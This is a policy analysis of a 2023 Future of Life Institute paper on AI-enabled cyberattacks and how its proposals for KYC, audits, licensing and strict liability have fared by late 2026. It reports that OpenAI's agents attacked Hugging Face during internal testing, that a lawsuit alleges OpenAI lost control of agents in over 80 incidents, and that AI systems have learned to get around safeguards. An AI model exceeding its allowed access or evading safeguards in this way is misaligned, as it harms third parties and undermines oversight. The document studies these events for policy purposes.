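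The bigger problem with KYC is that it only works while a company controls access to the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it could check who downloads them from its site, but not who gets a copy from someone else. Cloud companies could still check customers who rent huge amounts of computing power, but running a model takes far less than training it. KYC therefore delays misuse only when closed models are more dangerous than the open ones available. Even with closed models, a state-backed group can probably find someone who would pass the check to open an account.

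### Audits and permission to deploy

The auditors in the fifth proposal would check the model's safety, security and reliability, and attack it to see whether people could easily use or modify it for hacking. Chaudhry and Klein want the audit and the licence to come before release because a model is harder to contain afterwards.

The federal government has built an early testing system for AI models that does not require a formal licence. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google and Microsoft agreed to provide access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. CAISI, part of NIST, tests models under such agreements.

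Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary arrangement the following month. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

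Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that they amount to licensing. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and frequent critic of Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models.

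The administration finalised the details of its voluntary framework in August. It had not published them by 13 October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. An August report by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, indicates that some open models would be exempt from the review.

The US now has some of the compulsion that Chaudhry and Klein wanted, but not the public standards or independent auditors. This is arguably worse than a proper licensing scheme or a truly voluntary one. A developer can't easily challenge a decision when it doesn't know the criteria, and the public can't tell whether officials made the decision for safety or political reasons.

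Critics of licensing worry that it protects large companies, which can more easily pay for lawyers and withstand delays. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that even voluntary review could favour incumbents and slow innovation. A licence could also keep new models from defenders, and it might face a First Amendment challenge as a restriction on speech. A statute could address some of these objections with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Licensing would need a statute because, Just Security argues, the administration could not lawfully have created a licence without a basis in existing law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) suggests that the government's cyber benchmark could become the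 foundation of a mandatory system. One legislative proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, already includes independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press.

However, a deployment licence would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began during OpenAI's internal testing. Rules for dangerous models therefore have to apply before the developer is ready to sell them.

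### Who pays when an attacker uses AI?

Chaudhry and Klein argue that unclear liability gives developers too little reason to spend money on precautions. They propose strict liability when advanced AI systems cause or facilitate harm.

Suppose an attacker uses a company's model to disable a town's water plant, causing $50 million of damage. The attacker is abroad and will never pay. The company could have added a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 3% to 1%, reducing the expected damage by $1 million a year (0.02 × $50 million).

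Under negligence, the town must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to the damage. If the safeguard cost $400,000 a year, a court might well find that the company should have added it. If it cost $2 million, leaving it out was probably reasonable, and the town bears the loss. Under strict liability, the company pays in both cases if the town can show that the model contributed to the damage.

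Strict liability does not automatically produce more safeguards, though. A company that only compares costs would still refuse to spend $2 million to avoid $1 million in expected damages. In this simple case, both rules lead to the same precautions and differ only in who pays for the damage.

The better argument for strict liability is that courts may not be able to tell what reasonable care was. The town's lawyers would have to identify the training or monitoring step that would have stopped the attacker, in a system that even its developers don't fully understand. If they fail, the company can skip the $400,000 safeguard and pay nothing. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay even if the lawyers couldn't identify that step. This also gives the company a reason to consider not offering a risky model at all, even a carefully built one.

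The word "facilitate" is the weak point of the proposal. An attacker may use a model to write a script that was already available online, or that an open model would have written just as well. Makers of laptops and search engines also facilitate crimes in this sense. A utility that leaves its controllers open to the internet also shouldn't be able to make an AI company pay for all the damage. Congress could limit strict liability to cases where the model gave substantial help that the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere, and courts could reduce the award when the utility was careless. These limits would weaken the incentive somewhat but make the rule much fairer.

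No federal statute sets such a rule, so victims have to rely on general state law, which courts have barely tested on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, with claims including negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). That case concerns ChatGPT's dangers to its users, including minors, so it may not settle much about hacking.

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 is closer to the paper's subject. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control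 of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and the surrender of related profits. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

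These are still allegations, and even if California wins, the case would not establish strict liability of the kind Chaudhry and Klein proposed. According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices, which is an argument about fault. OpenAI was also running the agents itself, so the court won't have to decide how much responsibility a developer bears for a crime committed by someone else.

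### Gaps in the design

The details missing from the paper matter more now that governments have tried some of these ideas. The paper sets no computing threshold, so it is unclear whether registration would cover a few companies or hundreds. It also doesn't name a licensing body, which leaves unclear how open the process would be. CAISI works with industry on standards, while the NSA is an intelligence agency and its benchmark is classified. Chaudhry and Klein also don't say which proposals need an act of Congress, which matters because a president can easily revoke an executive order, as Trump did in 2025.

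The paper also doesn't estimate what its recommendations would cost, so officials can't use it to compare those costs with the attacks the measures would prevent. Audits may be a small expense for a leading AI company, but binding infrastructure standards could seriously burden a rural water utility unless someone else helps to pay.

The oddest gap is that the paper recommends no specific measure against the manipulation of important people. KYC and audits might keep some impostors away from the best models, but convincing voice cloning doesn't need an advanced model. In two sentences, Chaudhry and Klein could have recommended that officials take the obvious, cheap precautions of confirming unusual requests through a second channel, using login keys that don't work on fake websites, and keeping sensitive conversations on systems that verify who is speaking.

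| Request | State in December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum security for AI developers | No federal minimum; California requires large developers to publish their security practices | Only in part, under state law |
| AI in national cyber plans | The 2026 strategy covers AI; the incident response plan appears unfinished | Executive orders bind agencies |
| Standards for AI in cyber defence and infrastructure | Mostly guidance from NIST, CISA and Homeland Security | No AI-specific rule for operators in general |
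| Training-run registration and KYC | Trump revoked the federal reporting duties; the cloud rule is apparently unfinished | No |
| Audits and licensure | Early government access, with an unpublished framework | Officially no, but the government has restricted releases |
| Strict liability | No federal statute; state lawsuits against OpenAI | Not in the form proposed |

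## Who has used the paper, and how have its proposals changed?

There is no public sign that anyone outside the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has used the paper. A web search for the exact title given on FLI's page turns up no independent review and no outside page that cites it. Such a search can miss a footnote in a paywalled journal, a hearing transcript or a congressional aide's unpublished memo, so a few citations may exist. But an influential paper would probably have left some trace that was easy to find.

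In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published a report on AI and cyberattacks. FLI funded the report and Chaudhry co-wrote it, but none of its 56 footnotes cites his 2023 paper.

FLI itself has received plenty of attention. Two weeks after the paper came out, senators invited FLI's president to a forum on AI innovation, held on 24 October 2023, and he submitted the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023). The invitation shows that senators were interested in FLI, but it isn't evidence that they had read its six-page cybersecurity paper.

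### The submission to CISA

The clearest reuse of the paper is by FLI itself. On 19 February 2024, FLI answered CISA's request for comments on "secure by design" software, the idea that manufacturers should build security into a product instead of leaving customers to add it. Much of its response is the 2023 text with light edits. The passage on infrastructure standards keeps the original footnote numbers 4, 5 and 6, which belong to different notes in the new document.

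FLI kept three of the four threats and left out the manipulation of important people, probably only because it was not relevant. CISA had asked about software, and an attacker can trick an official without exploiting any software flaw.

FLI also kept five of the six recommendations, dropping only the minimum cybersecurity requirements for AI developers. This omission is harder to explain, because those requirements were arguably closest to what CISA had asked about. The submission still describes model theft, and protecting against it is the first of its four principles. But FLI no longer asks for a minimum number of security staff, and it mentions red-teaming and outside evaluation only as part of licensing audits.

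Some requests became milder. In 2023 Chaudhry and Klein wanted the government to "establish" minimum standards for AI in infrastructure, while the submission asks CISA to "promulgate guidance" for those standards. FLI also asks CISA to establish a licensing system or support others in doing so, which makes sense because CISA can't license AI models on its own authority. CISA can't rewrite liability law either, yet FLI left the request for strict liability almost unchanged.

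The main addition is a proposal for "provably safe" AI, from a September 2023 paper by Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Software would carry a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules, and special hardware would run only programs that have such a proof. AI would help find the proofs, since many would be too complex for people.

FLI overstates this research by calling it a "proof of concept" that developers can secure AI by design, because the research only describes how such systems might work. A proof also covers only what someone has specified precisely. A computer can check the rule "Never open this valve above a certain pressure", but it can't check "Never help a criminal", because the same code may serve a thief or a security tester. FLI recognises part of this problem and asks CISA to support shared technical definitions, because developers can't verify a system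 against specifications that nobody has standardised.

### The roundtable with the Federation of American Scientists

FLI's later work on AI and cyberattacks involved many more people. On 17 July 2025, FLI and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gathered about fifty experts from government, industry and universities at the National Press Club in Washington. Democratic members of Congress Ted Lieu and Bill Foster spoke at a dinner beforehand. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports the discussion.

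Participants broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws because these methods worked. One participant pointed out that people who already make plenty of money this way have little reason to build new tools. Participants were less alarmed than Chaudhry and Klein had been in 2023. Their finding is a little more credible because FLI, which funded the work, had no obvious interest in playing down the threat.

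The participants were more worried about deception. They expected defenders to use AI to find and patch flaws faster, which would lead attackers to increasingly target people instead of software. FLI had left deception, one of the group's main concerns, out of its CISA submission.

They also thought that security at the leading AI companies was too weak for the value of their model weights. According to the Federation of American Scientists, many companies still protected themselves more like universities or start-ups than like organizations guarding sensitive national technology. This is essentially the straw poll's claim, now with a date, a place and a rough attendance figure, but the report still doesn't identify who made it or how many agreed.

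Participants shared the 2023 paper's view that unclear liability gives companies too little reason to spend money on security. Several experts argued that companies had improved their security where liability existed.

These judgements all predate the events of 2026. Participants discussed AI systems that learn to get around safeguards to finish a task, which, according to the report, had so far been seen only in controlled experiments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than a year after the meeting. The finding about incremental use may have been right in July 2025, but it is poor evidence about attackers now.

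FAS drew eight policy options from the discussion. Four of them overlap at least partly with the 2023 list:

| 2023 recommendation | CISA submission (2024) | FAS policy options (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum security for AI developers | No separate item | Security standards, especially for model weights |
| AI in national cyber plans | Yes | Crisis playbooks and exercises |
| Standards for AI in cyber defence and infrastructure | Yes, as guidance | Only indirectly, through evaluation of models in critical systems |
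| Training-run registration and KYC | Yes | No |
| Audits and licensure | Yes | Evaluation before release and independent audits, but no licence |
| Strict liability | Yes | Liability, insurance and purchasing rules, without a specific call for strict liability |

The most important new option is public investment in AI for defence, including tools that find flaws, write patches and sort security alerts. Chaudhry and Klein had barely considered this in 2023. FAS also suggests more technical staff for the federal government, help for state and local governments, and talks with other countries about the worst risks. Participants doubted that CAISI had enough people or money to explain new AI systems to the rest of the government.

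The absence of licensing and registration from the list doesn't prove that FLI had given up on them. FAS wrote the list, offered it for discussion, and said that participants did not necessarily endorse it.

### "Converging Risks"

In May 2026 FAS published a longer report, again with FLI's money, on how AI affects biological, nuclear, cyber and military risks. More than 300 people had attended the workshops behind it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard formula from national security:

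risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence is the damage that follows. FAS doesn't put numbers on these, but multiplying them helps explain why it worries that AI could raise all three at once. If each rose by a quarter, the risk would almost double, since 1.25³ is about 1.95. The formula also means that a government can reduce the risk without regulating AI companies, for example by helping hospitals restore their computers quickly after an attack, though the 2023 paper has little on recovery.

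FAS wants stronger government expertise as a foundation for its other proposals. It also recommends better testing, rules for models, rules for how institutions use them, help for defenders, and preparation for attacks that succeed. Security for model weights would become stricter as models became more dangerous. The summary of these recommendations doesn't mention licences.

The report is more careful than the 2023 paper about who gets access to powerful models. It proposes that developers sometimes give vetted defenders and infrastructure operators early access to a new model so they have time to fix their systems. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that restrictions can delay useful work, and recommends clear criteria for access and regular reviews of whether the limits are still needed.

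### Chaudhry's paper on model weights

Chaudhry wrote a background paper on protecting model weights, one of three for the 2025 roundtable. It appears in the January 2026 report and is far more practical than the 2023 paper's paragraph on weight theft. His basic argument is that stealing a leading model costs a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train one.

He takes the details from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which identified 38 ways to steal or compromise weights. An employee might copy them to a drive, or a hacker might break into the company's network. Someone could also tamper with software from a supplier, reconstruct part of a model by querying it, or physically break into a data centre. RAND sorts attackers into five levels, from amateurs with little money to the best state intelligence services.

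Chaudhry then describes several defences. One is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area, so an attacker who takes over the operating system still can't read them. He admits this is difficult across the large clusters of chips used for training. Simpler measures include giving very few people access, requiring a second person to approve any export of the weights, isolating the training network from the internet, and keeping logs that nobody can alter.

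His section on insiders is about people, so it includes background checks and signs of disgruntlement. Since then, OpenAI's agents have run commands on the company's own research computers. Background checks don't work on AI agents, but limiting their access and requiring a second approver still could.

He is less definite about regulation than he was in 2023. Chaudhry and Klein said the government should adopt minimum requirements, whereas in the later paper he asks whether some measures should become mandatory if companies are slow to adopt them. This may be because the later paper was meant to start a discussion, and he does say that companies may need to be legally required to protect their models. His sourcing is better than before but still a bit careless, as the footnote for President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI leads to a different memorandum, on critical infrastructure.

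### Does FLI still want licensing?

FLI still wants the government to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, but its recent statements don't call this licensing.

In June 2024 it was explicit. A group of senators had published a roadmap for AI policy the month before, and the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) asked for independent audits and a licence before developers could distribute the most advanced models. The developer would have to prove that its model was safe enough. FLI also filled two of the gaps in the 2023 paper. It proposed a central federal regulator, which could start inside the Energy or Commerce Department, and it gave examples of thresholds. A model would need a licence if it exceeded any one of these:

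- 10²⁵ computing operations in training
- 100 billion weights (also called parameters)
- 2 trillion words or word fragments of training data
- a set score on a test of abilities or risks

These thresholds are not very consistent with each other. By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per weight per fragment, so a model at both the second and third limits would need only 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of the first limit. The limit on training data would also have covered some small models. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which came out that April, has only 8 billion weights and can run on a good laptop, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion fragments. FLI presented the numbers only as examples, but a regulator that used them would have spent much of its time on models that were not close to the frontier.

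The same document keeps strict liability for the most advanced models and adds a milder rule for those just below them, under which courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it could show otherwise. This would help victims who can't identify which precaution the company missed. The Future of Life Institute also wanted victims to be able to collect full compensation from any one of the companies responsible. The document's recommendations don't include KYC or a general register of training runs, but developers would have to share documents about their models with a new information-sharing centre.

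FLI made a similar case for licensing in a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and suggested that the regulator could resemble the agency that oversees car safety. FLI's proposal for President Trump's AI Action Plan instead emphasises protecting the presidency from a loss of control over AI, keeping AI free of ideological agendas, and protecting American workers. FLI was evidently adapting its language to the new administration.

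Government approval came up again when Trump set up voluntary testing in June 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who now leads FLI, called the order a step in the right direction but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". He wanted a mandatory government review before release, with the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. This is close to licensing, but a developer might be free to release a model if officials don't object by a deadline, whereas a licence would require their approval first. Aguirre also put the government in charge of the review, while the 2023 paper relied on independent auditors.

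FLI has since turned its attention to what AI companies do internally. On 28 September 2026, its director of policy called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). The 2023 paper proposed registering large training runs but did not propose restricting this kind of research.

Chaudhry's newest proposal is also stricter than the one he wrote with Klein. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, dated 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Its summary lists cyberattacks first among the dangers and doesn't mention licences or liability. Because the Act applies to use as well as deployment, it could cover a company's internal work as well as its products. This matters because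 the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. But a company can't test a system without running it, so the law would have to specify which tests count as use.
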